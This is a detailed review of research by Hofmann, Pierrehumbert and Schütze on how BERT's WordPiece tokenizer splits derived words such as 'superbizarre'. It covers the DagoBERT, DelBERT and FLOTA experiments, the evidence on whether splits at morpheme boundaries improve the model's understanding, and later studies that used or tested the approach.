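# Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze on tokenization and derivational morphology in BERT

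## How BERT splits words, and why that might distort their meaning

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into units from a fixed list, and a rare word usually ends up in several pieces. Between 2020 and 2022, Valentin Hofmann, Janet Pierrehumbert and Hinrich Schütze, of Oxford and LMU Munich, published three papers arguing that the tokenizer often cuts words in the wrong places and that the model then gets their meaning wrong. In *DagoBERT* (2020) they tested whether a model can produce words like "unwearable", and in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (2021) they tested how well it interprets such words. In 2022 they proposed a different way of cutting words, called FLOTA.

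The title of Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze's 2021 paper illustrates their criticism with the word "superbizarre". The tokenizer of BERT, the model they studied most, splits this word so that the first piece is "superb", which means a negative word begins with a positive one.

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze claim that BERT handles rare derived words better when the splits fall between meaningful parts. They also suggest that language models in general would gain from a vocabulary designed around word structure. Evidence for the first claim does not automatically support the second, which is much broader.

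### BERT and its vocabulary

BERT is a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). In the main training task, the procedure selects 15% of the units in a passage, hides most of them, and adjusts the model to predict the selected units from the text on both sides. People then fine-tune the model for a specific job by adding a small output layer and continuing to train all the weights on labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than the original training. For the tasks that Devlin and colleagues tried, it took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

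BERT reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Each token has its own vector, learned in training, which represents it at the model's input. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector is a list of 768 numbers, and twelve layers of computation then mix the vectors of neighbouring tokens. BERT doesn't receive a word's letters, so anything it computes about the word depends on the vectors of the word's tokens, the surrounding text and the weights learned in training.

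Three methods for building and applying such vocabularies are common:

- BPE, which GPT-2 uses, starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, as Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, set out; it then cuts new text by replaying the merges in order.
- WordPiece, BERT's method, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but Hofmann (2023), in *Computational Investigations of Derivational Morphology*, a doctoral thesis that collects the three papers, describes it as dividing the frequency of a pair by the frequencies of its halves, and it cuts new text by a different rule.
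- Unigram, which XLNet uses and which comes from Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, works from the other end, pruning a very large vocabulary and choosing for each word the cut whose tokens have the highest product of probabilities.

None of these methods uses a list of stems and affixes. They reflect word structure only to the extent that it shows up in letter statistics, a weakness that Bostrom and Durrett (2020) had already criticized in BPE in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*.

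### The longest match

WordPiece repeatedly cuts off the longest beginning of the remaining text that matches a vocabulary entry, until nothing is left (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*).

The word "overseasoned", said of a dish with too much salt, is not in BERT's vocabulary, so WordPiece drops letters from the end until it reaches a string that is, "overseas". The remaining letters, "oned", are in the vocabulary as a word-internal piece, so the word is split into `overseas` and `##oned`. BERT therefore receives a word about cooking as a word about foreign travel followed by a meaningless fragment.

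Both `over` and `seasoned` are in the vocabulary, but the rule works from left to right without comparing complete splits, so once `overseas` matches, it doesn't try `over`.

WordPiece has separate tokens for the same letters at the start of a word and inside one, and it marks the word-internal token with ##. `wear` and `##wear` therefore have different vectors, and any similarity between them has to come from training. Adding a prefix moves the stem inside the word, so a clean split requires the ## version of the stem. BERT has `##wear`, so it splits "unwearable" cleanly into `un`, `##wear`, `##able`. But of the 20,259 stems that Hofmann and colleagues counted in BERT's vocabulary in the DagoBERT study, only 795 (about 4%) have a ## version. "Allowed" is not one of them, and "unallowed" becomes `una`, `##llo`, `##wed`.

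WordPiece splits suffixed words better than prefixed ones because a suffixed word still begins with its stem. When it splits a suffixed word badly, the cause is often a change in spelling. "Applausive" drops the final e of "applause", and WordPiece's vocabulary has no entry for "applaus", so the result is `app`, `##laus`, `##ive`. In the 2021 paper, Hofmann and colleagues estimated how often WordPiece splits words badly by checking whether it keeps the stem in one piece. On average, it fails about 90% of the time across prefixes and about half the time across suffixes. They call this a conservative estimate because the rest of the word may be split badly even when the stem is intact.

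### Derived words and rare words

All these examples involve derivation, which makes new words out of old ones by adding affixes ("wear", "unwearable"). Linguists distinguish it from inflection, which gives the forms of a single word ("wear", "wears"). The boundary is fuzzy, but clear cases of each behave differently. Hofmann illustrates this with an invented verb, "barp". Any English speaker will supply "barps", "barped" and "barping", but can't tell whether the word "barper" exists, or whether it would mean a person who barps or a tool for barping. Inflected forms are required by grammar, whereas people coin derivatives when they have something to say. Many possible derivatives therefore never appear. English has "harden" from "hard", for example, but no "colden" from "cold".

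Affixes also differ in productivity, meaning how readily speakers use them to make new words. Speakers can add "ness" to almost any English adjective, but they rarely use "th", as in "warmth", to make new words. A productive affix therefore appears in many words that are used only once. For the DagoBERT study, Hofmann and colleagues searched public Reddit posts for words that combine BERT's stems with productive affixes, and found 413,271 different ones. Of those with a single prefix, 60,236 occurred once, such as "antijonny", and only 6,611 occurred between 64 and 127 times.

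Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze look for problems in derived words because a tokenizer gives whole entries to common words and splits rare ones, and many rare words are derivatives. The proportion varies by source. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, a later study of another model, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) took 2,835 uncommon but established English words from a list that psychologists use, and could analyse 1,005 of them, about a third, as a simpler word plus affixes. The proportion is presumably higher in forum posts, which contain coinages such as "antijonnys", though they also contain many rare names and typing errors that have no stem to preserve.

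### Storing a meaning or computing it

Splitting a word in the wrong place doesn't obviously do any harm. The token `##oned` has no meaning, but neither do most letters, and people read those without difficulty. In their 2021 paper, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze argue that bad splits should matter for certain words, and explain why.

The paper starts from an old dispute in psycholinguistics over how people understand complex words. One view is that the mind stores the meaning of "happiness" as a whole, and the other is that it computes the meaning from "happy" and "ness". Dual-route models allow both. In the parallel version both processes always run, while in a serial version the mind computes a meaning only when it finds none stored.

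Hofmann and colleagues say that BERT amounts to a serial dual-route model, with two places where a stored meaning can sit. One is the vocabulary, where a common word has a token and therefore a vector of its own. The other is the model's weights: if a word gets cut up but turns up often enough in training, BERT can learn what that particular sequence of tokens means. Only when both fail does BERT have to build the meaning from the tokens. Their examples all end in "ize":

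| Word | WordPiece tokens | Do the cuts fall on morpheme boundaries? | Occurrences in English Wikipedia | Where BERT gets the meaning, on the authors' account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stabilize | `stabilize` | no cuts | not given | its own vector |
| finalize | `final`, `##ize` | yes | 2,540 | the weights |
| mobilize | `mob`, `##ili`, `##ze` | no | 6,904 | the weights |
| tribalize | `tribal`, `##ize` | yes | 0 | computed from the tokens |
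| templatize | `te`, `##mp`, `##lat`, `##ize` | no | 0 | computed from the tokens |

The prediction comes from comparing the last four rows. WordPiece always splits a given word the same way, so BERT can learn what the sequence `mob`, `##ili`, `##ze` means as a whole from seeing "mobilize" in training, even though the individual pieces make little sense. "Finalize" should therefore have little advantage over "mobilize". BERT has not learned a meaning for the whole sequence in "templatize", so it has only the tokens and the surrounding sentence to go on, and of the four tokens only `##ize` has a reasonably steady meaning across the words it appears in. "Tribalize", by contrast, has two meaningful tokens. A bad split should therefore hurt BERT's performance a good deal on words it has rarely or never seen, but not much on common ones.

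Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze require only that every cut fall on a boundary between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word. A token can therefore contain more than one morpheme. They accept `tribal` as a token, for example, although it contains both "tribe" and "al", and they cite linguistic evidence that speakers treat frequent groups of morphemes as wholes.

### How separate are the two routes?

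The authors write that the parallel with serial models "follows logically from the structure of PLMs" (pretrained language models). This seems right for the vocabulary, because the longest-match rule looks up the whole word first and splits it only if that lookup fails.

After that, nothing in BERT's structure is serial. "Mobilize" and "templatize" go through the same twelve layers and the same weights. There is no step at which a search for a stored meaning comes back empty and some other procedure takes over. Whether the weights hold anything specific to "mobilize", and how far that outweighs what `mob` contributes on its own, depends on training, and one has to measure it. The authors partly grant this in a footnote, where they expect storage and computation to form a continuum and leave the closer analysis for later. (Absence from Wikipedia is also only a rough sign that BERT never met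 a word, given the 800 million words of books.)

Researchers have since done some of that measuring, mostly on newer models that predict text from left to right. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. They gave it words that its tokenizer splits into several pieces, then copied the model's internal vector at the last piece into a new prompt asking the model to repeat the word. The model did so for 77.4% of the words, using the vector from at least one layer. They also found signs of the whole word in the output of the model's feed-forward layers, which other research treats as a kind of memory, before the word became readable in the vector itself. This looks a lot like retrieval from the weights. The other 22.6% of words may be missing from the weights, or the method may have failed to detect them.

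In another experiment, more directly relevant to "mobilize", they took words that have their own token and split them at random, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In 93.2% of cases, the vector at the last piece matched the original word's token in at least one layer. So, at least in this model, splitting a familiar word at random does little to stop the model identifying it. Models also merge the pieces early. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process across twelve models and found that it takes either one to five layers or five to ten, depending on how the model encodes word order.

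The idea of a clean switch between routes has less support. In the 2024 study, Hofmann and colleagues looked at how GPT-J, an open model with public training data, chooses between "ity" and "ness" when turning adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "ish" practically always take "ness". If GPT-J formed such nouns by rule, their frequency in training should not affect its preference. But its preference for the attested form was stronger for frequent nouns than for rare ones in all ten classes of adjective, including the most regular. With invented adjectives in "ous", where usage is mixed, a model based on analogy to remembered words matched about 70% of GPT-J's choices, against 66% for the better of two rule-based models. So GPT-J seems to use stored examples even when it computes a form. This does not obviously help BERT with "templatize", because BERT would still have to recognise the similarity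 to remembered words from the tokens, and `te`, `##mp`, `##lat` is a poor clue to "template".

Studies of other kinds of expression also suggest that the difference between stored and computed meanings is one of degree. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, trained a classifier to recognise the preposition "up" from a model's internal vectors, then applied it to phrases like "pick up". In all four text models they tried, the more frequent the phrase, the less its "up" resembled the ordinary preposition. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the vectors of words such as "walk" into a part belonging to the word, a part belonging to nouns or verbs in general, and a remainder specific to, say, "walk" as a verb. That remainder made up 10% to 25% of the total in the final layer and partly shared directions with the other two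 components. Neither study concerns derivatives, however, and nearly all the words in the second are single tokens.

The prediction about rare words doesn't require the compartments. It requires only that BERT depend less on the meanings of the individual tokens the more often the whole word appeared in its training data. The harm from a bad split should then fade gradually as words become more common, with no cutoff. When Hofmann and colleagues sorted their test words by frequency, the advantage of good splits did fade among common words.

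## Experiments that gave BERT the same words cut differently

Researchers can test whether a bad split does harm by changing only the split and keeping the model and its vocabulary fixed. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze did this on a small scale at the end of the DagoBERT study, and a year later they made it the main experiment of the "superbizarre" paper. Most of the DagoBERT study is about whether BERT can form derivatives, but the authors had to work around WordPiece first to test that.

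### Guessing the missing prefix

Hofmann and colleagues collected almost 124 million Reddit sentences, each 10 to 100 words long and containing one of their 413,271 derivatives. A program found the derivatives by stripping known affixes (48 prefixes and 44 suffixes) from words and checking whether the rest was one of BERT's stems, allowing for some spelling changes. When they checked 100 words per affix by hand, the program had analysed 96% of them correctly.

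Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze kept only words that occur fewer than 128 times in their Reddit data, because BERT might have memorized common ones. They sorted these into seven frequency bins: one occurrence, two or three, four to seven, and so on up to 64 to 127. Even words in the top bin occur on average 3.5 times per billion words. BERT's training text has 3.3 billion words, so such a word would appear in it perhaps a dozen times if it is as common in Wikipedia and books as on Reddit.

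BERT gets a sentence with a gap, such as "this jacket is ___", and the stem "wear", and has to rank the possible affixes. Only the affix that the Reddit user wrote counts as correct. "Superwearable" would make sense for a jacket, but it counts as an error if the user wrote "unwearable", so the scores somewhat understate how often a model picks an affix that makes sense.

The measure is mean reciprocal rank. Suppose "anti" is the missing prefix in three test sentences, and the model ranks it first, third and twelfth. The reciprocals of these ranks are 1, 1/3 and 1/12, but any rank below tenth counts as 0. The score for "anti" is (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3, or .444. The final score is the average over all prefixes, so a rare prefix weighs as much as a common one.

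DagoBERT is BERT fine-tuned on this task. The main model it is compared with is an LSTM, an older type of neural network, which processes the sentence from both ends and the stem letter by letter. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze tested the models under two conditions. In one, the training and test data share no stems; in the other, they may.

| Model | Prefix score, unseen stems | Prefix score, stems may be shared |
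|---|---|---|
| DagoBERT | .398 | .728 |
| BERT, training only a new output layer | .333 | .614 |
| BERT with no further training | .273 | .272 |
| LSTM | .131 | .623 |
| Random ranking | .064 | .065 |

The high scores in the right-hand column seem to come mostly from memorization. For words that occur only once, DagoBERT scored .373 when training and test data could share stems and .375 when they couldn't, so training on the same stem with a different prefix didn't help. In the top frequency bin, the scores were .957 and .417, presumably because the same derivative appeared in both training and test sentences when stems could be shared, and the model only had to recall it.

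The scores on unseen stems are therefore the better test of whether a model has learned what prefixes do. BERT with no training for the task scored twice as high as an LSTM trained for it. DagoBERT's errors were often near misses, such as "inter" for "intra", though it also tended to confuse opposites like "pro" and "anti". Suffixes were somewhat easier (.421 for DagoBERT with unseen stems), probably because the sentence's grammar shows whether the gap needs a noun, a verb or an adjective.

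### Four ways to present "unallowed"

BERT got these scores on words that the authors had cut for it. To ask BERT for the prefix of "unallowed", one has to put a gap before the stem, but "allowed", like most stems, has no word-internal token to put after the gap. Hofmann and colleagues tried four ways around this, using BERT with no further training:

| Presentation | Input for "unallowed" | Score |
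|---|---|---|
| Hyphen | `un`, `-`, `allowed` | .272 |
| Word-initial stem, no hyphen | `un`, `allowed` | .226 |
| Stem in word-internal pieces | `un`, `##all`, `##owed` | .199 |
| Estimated vector for the missing token | `un`, a computed stand-in for `##allowed` | .171 |

The hyphen gave the best results in every frequency bin, and the authors used it for all their later work on prefixes. It lets BERT use the ordinary token `allowed`, which has a well-trained vector. It also produces a sequence found in normal text, since WordPiece always splits a hyphenated word like "anti-war" into prefix, hyphen and stem. Without the hyphen, BERT receives `un` and `allowed` as if they were two separate words. Omitting it may therefore favour prefixes that are also words, such as "over" and "under", though the authors don't report testing this.

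The estimated vector did worst, but that is weak evidence against the idea behind it. To compute such vectors, the authors fitted a matrix that turns a word-initial vector into a word-internal one, using the stems that have both. Only 795 stems do, and each vector has 768 numbers, so the fit has almost as many unknowns as examples for each number it predicts. Such a fit usually works badly on new cases. A properly trained vector for `##allowed` might have done much better.

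### Valid cuts against WordPiece's cuts

After choosing the hyphen, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze compared it directly with WordPiece. They gave BERT sentences that each contained a prefixed derivative and had it classify whether the word was possible there. Half of the examples were real, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the other half, they attached a randomly chosen wrong affix to the stem and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. One classifier received the words with hyphens, and the other received them as WordPiece cuts them.

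When BERT's weights were frozen and training adjusted only a layer of 769 parameters on top, accuracy was .669 for the valid cuts and .591 for WordPiece's. When the whole model was fine-tuned, accuracy was .793 for the valid cuts and .758 for WordPiece's.

With its weights frozen, BERT learned nothing new about derivation, so any information about "un" and "allowed" was already in those weights. WordPiece's cuts made it harder to use. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as a blurring of knowledge that is "in principle available". Fine-tuning narrowed the gap from 7.8 points to 3.5, so BERT can partly learn to compensate for bad cuts when it has labelled examples.

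### DelBERT and the "superbizarre" experiments

In the 2021 paper, Hofmann and colleagues tested BERT's understanding of meaning more directly than by having it judge whether a word is possible. They had it classify derivatives with no sentence around them. They compared ordinary BERT with what they call DelBERT, which has the same pretrained model and vocabulary and differs only in receiving words cut into stem and affixes. "Superbizarre" becomes `super`, `-`, `bizarre`, and "applausive" becomes `applause`, `##ive`, with the lost e put back.

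The labels come from where people used the words. The model classifies words from Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with labels based on the reviews' star ratings. It classifies words from arXiv, the archive of scientific papers, as physics or computer science, and words from Reddit as coming from entertainment or discussion forums. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze trained each model with 20 random seeds so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky run. The scores are F1, which combines the share of words assigned to a class that belong there with the share of the class's words that the model finds.

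| Task | DelBERT | BERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, sentiment | .639 | .624 | .015 |
| arXiv, topic | .723 | .700 | .023 |
| Reddit, topic | .701 | .664 | .037 |

To find the source of DelBERT's advantage, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze also trained models that received only the stem. On arXiv and Reddit, these models did about as well as BERT or better, even though BERT had the whole word. WordPiece's cuts apparently hurt BERT's performance at least as much as removing every affix would have. The stem-only models still did worse than DelBERT on all three tasks, and the gap was largest on Amazon. This makes sense because a stem usually indicates a word's topic but often not its sentiment. For example, adding "un" makes "amazing" negative and "biased" positive.

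Hofmann and colleagues then looked at the words that DelBERT reliably got right and BERT reliably got wrong. They found three kinds of failure:

- In "superannoying", WordPiece finds the prefix but has no word-internal token for the stem, so it breaks "annoying" into `##ann`, `##oy`, `##ing`.
- In "applausive", WordPiece loses the stem because its spelling changes.
- In "inkinetic", WordPiece fuses the prefix with the first letter of the stem, so the word begins with `ink`.

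The last kind, which also includes "superbizarre" and "overseasoned", is probably the most harmful, because BERT loses the stem and also gets a misleading clue. The other two kinds leave it with fragments that mean very little.

Two of these failures occur only in words with a prefix, and BERT classified prefixed words much less accurately than suffixed ones. Later tests found the same problem with prefixes in larger models that had to produce the words. WordPiece already cuts many suffixed words correctly. For example, BERT and DelBERT receive the same tokens for "tribalize". The differences in the table are averages that include such words, for which good cuts could not change the result.

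Only the 2021 experiment supports the dual-route account's prediction about frequency. In that experiment, DelBERT's lead over BERT was larger among rare words than among common ones. In the earlier test of possible and impossible words, with frozen weights, the advantage of valid cuts instead grew with frequency, from 6.2 points for words that occur once to 9.0 points in the top bin. The two results may not conflict, since even the top bin holds words that were very rare in BERT's training data. Each bin also had its own classifier, and the top bin had nearly ten times as many sentences as the bottom one, which could easily have widened the gap.

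### How much the comparison can show

BERT and DelBERT share a vocabulary and start from the same pretrained weights, so neither the vocabulary nor the pretraining can explain the difference in their results. Most comparisons of tokenizers lack this control because they have to train a new model for each tokenizer, and the vocabulary, input length and number of passes through the training text tend to change together.

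The tasks leave little room for improvement, so the gains of 1.5 to 3.7 points are larger than they look. The labels are noisy because a word that appears in a bad review isn't necessarily negative. On samples of the words, human accuracy was only 71 to 78%, and guessing would give 50%. If F1 and accuracy are treated as roughly comparable, 3.7 points is about a seventh of the gap between guessing and human accuracy. Human accuracy isn't a strict upper limit, since the models learned from labelled words and could pick up habits of a forum that an outsider wouldn't know.

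Gow-Smith, Phelps and colleagues (2024), in *Word Boundary Information Isn't Useful for Encoder Language Models*, trained models of four sizes with WordPiece and tested them on the arXiv and Reddit words. Increasing the model from 6 million to 370 million parameters, and the training text from 250 million to 23 billion tokens, raised the average F1 by 2.9 points, from 65.7 to 68.6 out of 100. DelBERT's average gain over BERT on the same two tasks is 3.0 points. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but better cuts apparently raised scores about as much as using a model some sixty times larger and trained on far more text. Gow-Smith (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Space-Aware Subword Tokenisation and Complex Word Processing in Language Models*, likewise concludes that scores on these words depend much less on model size, and much more on the tokenizer, than scores on other tasks do.

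The experiments support only limited conclusions because the words are all English and every stem is already a token in BERT's vocabulary. Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces*, point out that this choice of words is fair to BERT but makes the results less general for other models. They also left out the Amazon task because more of its words are uninformative. When a stem isn't in the vocabulary, BERT gets it in pieces even if the word is analysed perfectly, and DelBERT's results don't show how much good cuts would help in that case.

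### The boundary or the familiar stem?

The prefixed words pose a more serious problem. WordPiece splits `superbizarre` into `superb`, `##iza`, `##rre`, while DelBERT splits it into `super`, `-`, `bizarre`. DelBERT's split follows the morpheme boundary, but it also restores `bizarre`, the token used whenever that word appeared in BERT's training text. Part of the gain may therefore come from the familiar token rather than the position of the cut. This is an inference from the design, since neither paper separates the two effects, but the strong results of the stem-only models also suggest it.

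The four versions of "unallowed" do little to separate the effect of a familiar stem from the effect of valid cuts. The version with `un`, `allowed` scored 2.7 points higher than the one with `un`, `##all`, `##owed`, which suggests that the familiar stem helps, but the second version also cuts the stem in the middle. The only comparison that changes one thing is between `un`, `-`, `allowed` and `un`, `allowed`, which have the same stem token and the same boundary. Adding the hyphen raised the score by 4.6 points.

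If familiar stems fully explained DelBERT's results, a tokenizer that uses the same token for a stem wherever it appears should do as well without hyphens. In 2022, Gow-Smith and colleagues built such tokenizers by removing the marks that distinguish word-initial from word-internal tokens, and trained new models with them. Without being given any analysis of the words, the Unigram version scored 72.3 to 72.5 on the arXiv test, against 72.3 for DelBERT. On Reddit it scored only 68.8 to 69.0, against DelBERT's 70.1. The same change to BPE made almost no difference. In one comparison, the arXiv score went from 70.2 to 70.0 and the Reddit score from 66.6 to 66.9. Sharing tokens between positions evidently isn't enough. These tokenizers also cut words in different places from the originals, as does the WordPiece version that Gow-Smith and colleagues tested in 2024, which gained about one point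 at every model size. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether the gains come from familiar stems or from where the words are cut.

The BERT experiments lack a control in which the cuts are equally regular but wrong. Antall and Saha (2026), in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?*, ran one for Tagalog, which marks some verb forms by inserting letters inside the root, so "sulat" (write) becomes "sumulat" (wrote). Their tokenizer takes out the inserted "um" and gives the model the whole root. This beat BPE by 0.84 to 3.40 points on a standard measure of translation quality. They then made the tokenizer remove the wrong letters from the same words, always in the same way for a given word. This version did about as well. Of the two settings where they ran it, the correct analysis scored 0.055 points lower in one and 0.661 points higher in the other, both well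 below the variation between training runs.

That result doesn't transfer directly to DelBERT. Antall and Saha trained models with under two million parameters from scratch, and such small models can adapt to any consistent way of cutting words. BERT was trained before the cuts were changed, so a scrambled "superbizarre" would leave it with fragments it had no chance to learn. A fairer control would add a trained word-internal token for each stem, such as `##bizarre`, and compare `super`, `##bizarre` with the hyphenated version. If the two scored about the same, the hyphen and the word-initial token would not be needed to explain DelBERT's gain.

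## Changing the tokenizer: FLOTA and models trained with other segmentations

DelBERT can only handle words that a program has already split into stem and affixes. A year later, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Method to Mitigate Undesirable Properties of Pretrained Language Model Tokenizers*, Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert (2022) proposed a method that doesn't need this step. FLOTA (Few Longest Token Approximation) keeps a model's vocabulary but changes how words are split into tokens. Users switch to it when they fine-tune the model, and it adds no parameters. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, which use the three common kinds of tokenizer.

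### Taking the longest piece first

If the vocabulary contains the whole word, FLOTA leaves it alone. Otherwise it works as follows:

1. Find the longest string anywhere in the word that is in the vocabulary. If two are equally long, take the one further left.
2. Keep that string as a token and put hyphens in its place, so that letters on either side of the gap can't join up.
3. Do the same with the remaining letters, and stop after k tokens or when no letters remain.
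4. Put the tokens back in the order in which they appear in the word.

With k = 2, FLOTA splits "undesirable" into `un` and `desirable`. The vocabulary contains neither the whole word nor either of its ten-letter substrings, but it does contain one of the three nine-letter substrings, `desirable`. FLOTA replaces those letters with nine hyphens, leaving `un`, which is also in the vocabulary. WordPiece, which works from the left, produces `und`, `es`, `ira`, `ble`.

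FLOTA discards any letters left over after k tokens. Hofmann and colleagues argue that a split that keeps the important parts of a word but loses a few letters can be better than one that covers every letter but destroys the word's structure. Stopping early should lose little information, since the longest strings are usually the most informative, but how much it loses depends on the task. With k = 1, "undesirable" becomes `desirable`, which may not matter for finding a text's topic but would be disastrous for judging its sentiment.

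FLOTA has no list of morphemes and relies on long strings usually being meaningful. This works for "superbizarre", because `bizarre` has seven letters and `superb` only six. It fails for "overseasoned", because `overseas` and `seasoned` both have eight letters and the published pseudocode takes the one on the left, which gives `overseas`, `oned`, the same bad split that WordPiece makes. FLOTA also can't restore the missing e in "applausive", since it only returns strings that are in the word.

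The paper doesn't explain how FLOTA handles BERT's separate word-internal tokens. Few stems have one, so the `desirable` in `un`, `desirable` is presumably the ordinary word-initial token. If so, FLOTA has the same complication as DelBERT, because it changes where the word is split and also gives the model a more familiar token.

### Agreement with human segmentations

Hofmann and colleagues checked the cuts against CELEX and LADEC, two databases in which people have marked the parts of English words. For each model, they chose about 11,000 words made of a prefix and a stem, a stem and a suffix, or two stems. The table gives the share of words that each method cut exactly as the annotators did, with k = 2 for FLOTA.

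| Model | Standard tokenizer | FLOTA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (WordPiece) | .664 | .896 |
| GPT-2 (BPE) | .625 | .861 |
| XLNet (Unigram) | .724 | .922 |

The score of .724 for XLNet's standard tokenizer slightly understates how well it segments words. Unigram sometimes produces a separate token for the start of a word, so "americanize" becomes `_`, `american`, `ize`, which counts as an error. When Hofmann and colleagues instead compared the two longest tokens with the human segmentation, the score was .756.

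The first token FLOTA picks is also more often the stem. For GPT-2, it was the stem in 84.5% of the words, while the standard tokenizer's longest token was the stem in 67.4%. With two tokens per word, FLOTA recovered about 99% of the marked parts, while the standard tokenizers needed four tokens to do as well.

These are close to best-case results, because the test includes only words whose two parts are both in the model's vocabulary. This allows a clean comparison of two rules for using one vocabulary, but doesn't show how often rare words in ordinary text meet the condition. *ByteSpan* (2025), which proposes another tokenizer, points out the same restriction in a later benchmark. It is a bigger problem there because tokenizers with different vocabularies are scored on different words.

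Like WordPiece, FLOTA is a greedy method, which means it never compares complete splits. In *Greed is All You Need*, Uzan, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) compared seven ways of applying a vocabulary to English, using measures from morphology, cognitive science and information theory. Greedy methods did surprisingly well with the most common tokenizers. None of the measures involves running a language model, so they don't show whether the model benefits.

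### Classifying the titles of papers

Hofmann and colleagues tested that by having the three models assign arXiv papers to one of 20 subareas from the title alone. They ran separate tests for computer science, mathematics and physics, with 2,000 titles per subject in the small version and 20,000 in the large one. They favoured titles with many prefixed words to make the language hard. They also tried a noisy version, in which they deleted each space between words with a probability of 30% in the evaluation data but not the training data. The scores are F1 on the test sets, averaged over the three subjects, with the standard tokenizer first and FLOTA second.

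| Model | Small set | Large set | Small set, spaces deleted | Large set, spaces deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .470 / .485 | .659 / .661 | .412 / .447 | .554 / .632 |
| GPT-2 | .324 / .382 | .507 / .542 | .315 / .357 | .463 / .518 |
| XLNet | .454 / .428 | .641 / .646 | .397 / .421 | .589 / .623 |

On clean text, only GPT-2 shows a convincing benefit, with improvements in all three subjects on both sets. BERT gained only 0.2 points on the large set. Its gain on the small set comes entirely from physics, where its score rose from .504 to .567, while its scores in computer science and mathematics fell slightly. XLNet's loss on the small set comes mostly from computer science, where its score dropped from .489 to .415. These changes on the small sets may well be noise, because each test set has only 400 titles across 20 classes and the paper gives a single score per model, with no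 measure of variation across training runs.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that FLOTA helped most where the original segmentation was worst. GPT-2, whose BPE tokenizer had the lowest agreement with the human annotators, gained the most, and XLNet, whose Unigram tokenizer had the highest, gained the least. This fits their argument, but the three models compared also differ in many other ways. They also take GPT-2's low scores as a sign that BPE is poorly suited to complex language. But GPT-2 processes text only from left to right, which is a disadvantage in classification with any tokenizer.

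The results with deleted spaces are much stronger. FLOTA helped every model on both sets. On the large set, deleting spaces lowered BERT's score by about 3 points with FLOTA and about 10 without it. Here FLOTA mainly recovers whole words that have run together, which is useful but has little to do with affixes. It can do this because it looks for long matches anywhere in the string.

FLOTA also shortens the input, which reduces the computation a model needs. The physics titles in the large set average 12.9 tokens with WordPiece, 11.6 with FLOTA at k = 4 and 8.3 at k = 1. On the small sets, limiting BERT to one token per word lowered its score by less than 2 points with FLOTA, and by more than 6 when Hofmann and colleagues kept only WordPiece's first token. The longest piece of a word therefore contains most of the information BERT needs, at least for identifying topics.

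Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze note that at small values of k, FLOTA often discards suffixes, which matter for tasks such as identifying parts of speech. They also expect it to help little with languages such as Arabic, because it can only return unbroken strings from the existing vocabulary, and Arabic builds many words by fitting vowels between the consonants of a root.

### What happened when others used FLOTA

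Jumelet, Langedijk and colleagues (2023), a team from the University of Amsterdam, trained a model from scratch with FLOTA. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* describes their entry in a contest to train language models on only 10 million words. They tested their models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50. With FLOTA their model scored 57.8, against 73.1 to 76.6 for the other versions, and they list the method among approaches that "were not entirely successful".

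Jumelet and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary of 10,000 tokens caused the drop, but they are still surprised by how large it is. The letters FLOTA discards could explain it. A small vocabulary breaks words into more pieces, so a limit on tokens per word removes more of each word, and the missing endings often determine whether a sentence is grammatical. If two sentences differ only in an ending that FLOTA drops, the model receives the same input for both. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the authors' warning about suffixes.

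Hebrew looks like a better case for FLOTA because it writes "and" and "the" as prefixes on the following word, and a tokenizer that works from the left can easily miss a word behind them. Golan Hashiloni, Kasabe Nokai and colleagues (2025), in *A Language Model for Clinical Timeline Extraction*, added about 2,000 medical tokens to the vocabulary of a Hebrew version of BERT and continued its pretraining on five million hospital records. They used FLOTA in this stage as well as in fine-tuning so that the new tokens would appear in the model's input, for instance the one for "adrenaline" when a record contains the Hebrew for "and the adrenaline".

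Golan Hashiloni and colleagues found that FLOTA made no significant difference on two tasks that involved working out the order of events in patients' records. One task used notes from internal medicine and emergency wards, and the other used notes from oncology. They repeated each fine-tuning run 15 times. FLOTA may have had little to change. The model's vocabulary already held 128,000 tokens, so it kept many words whole, and a sample of the records came to 1.321 million tokens with FLOTA and 1.319 million without it.

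### Training models with different tokenizers

In their three papers, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze never tested the recommendation that language models should have a vocabulary informed by morphology, because they always started from an already trained model with a fixed vocabulary. Testing it requires training models that differ only in their tokenizers.

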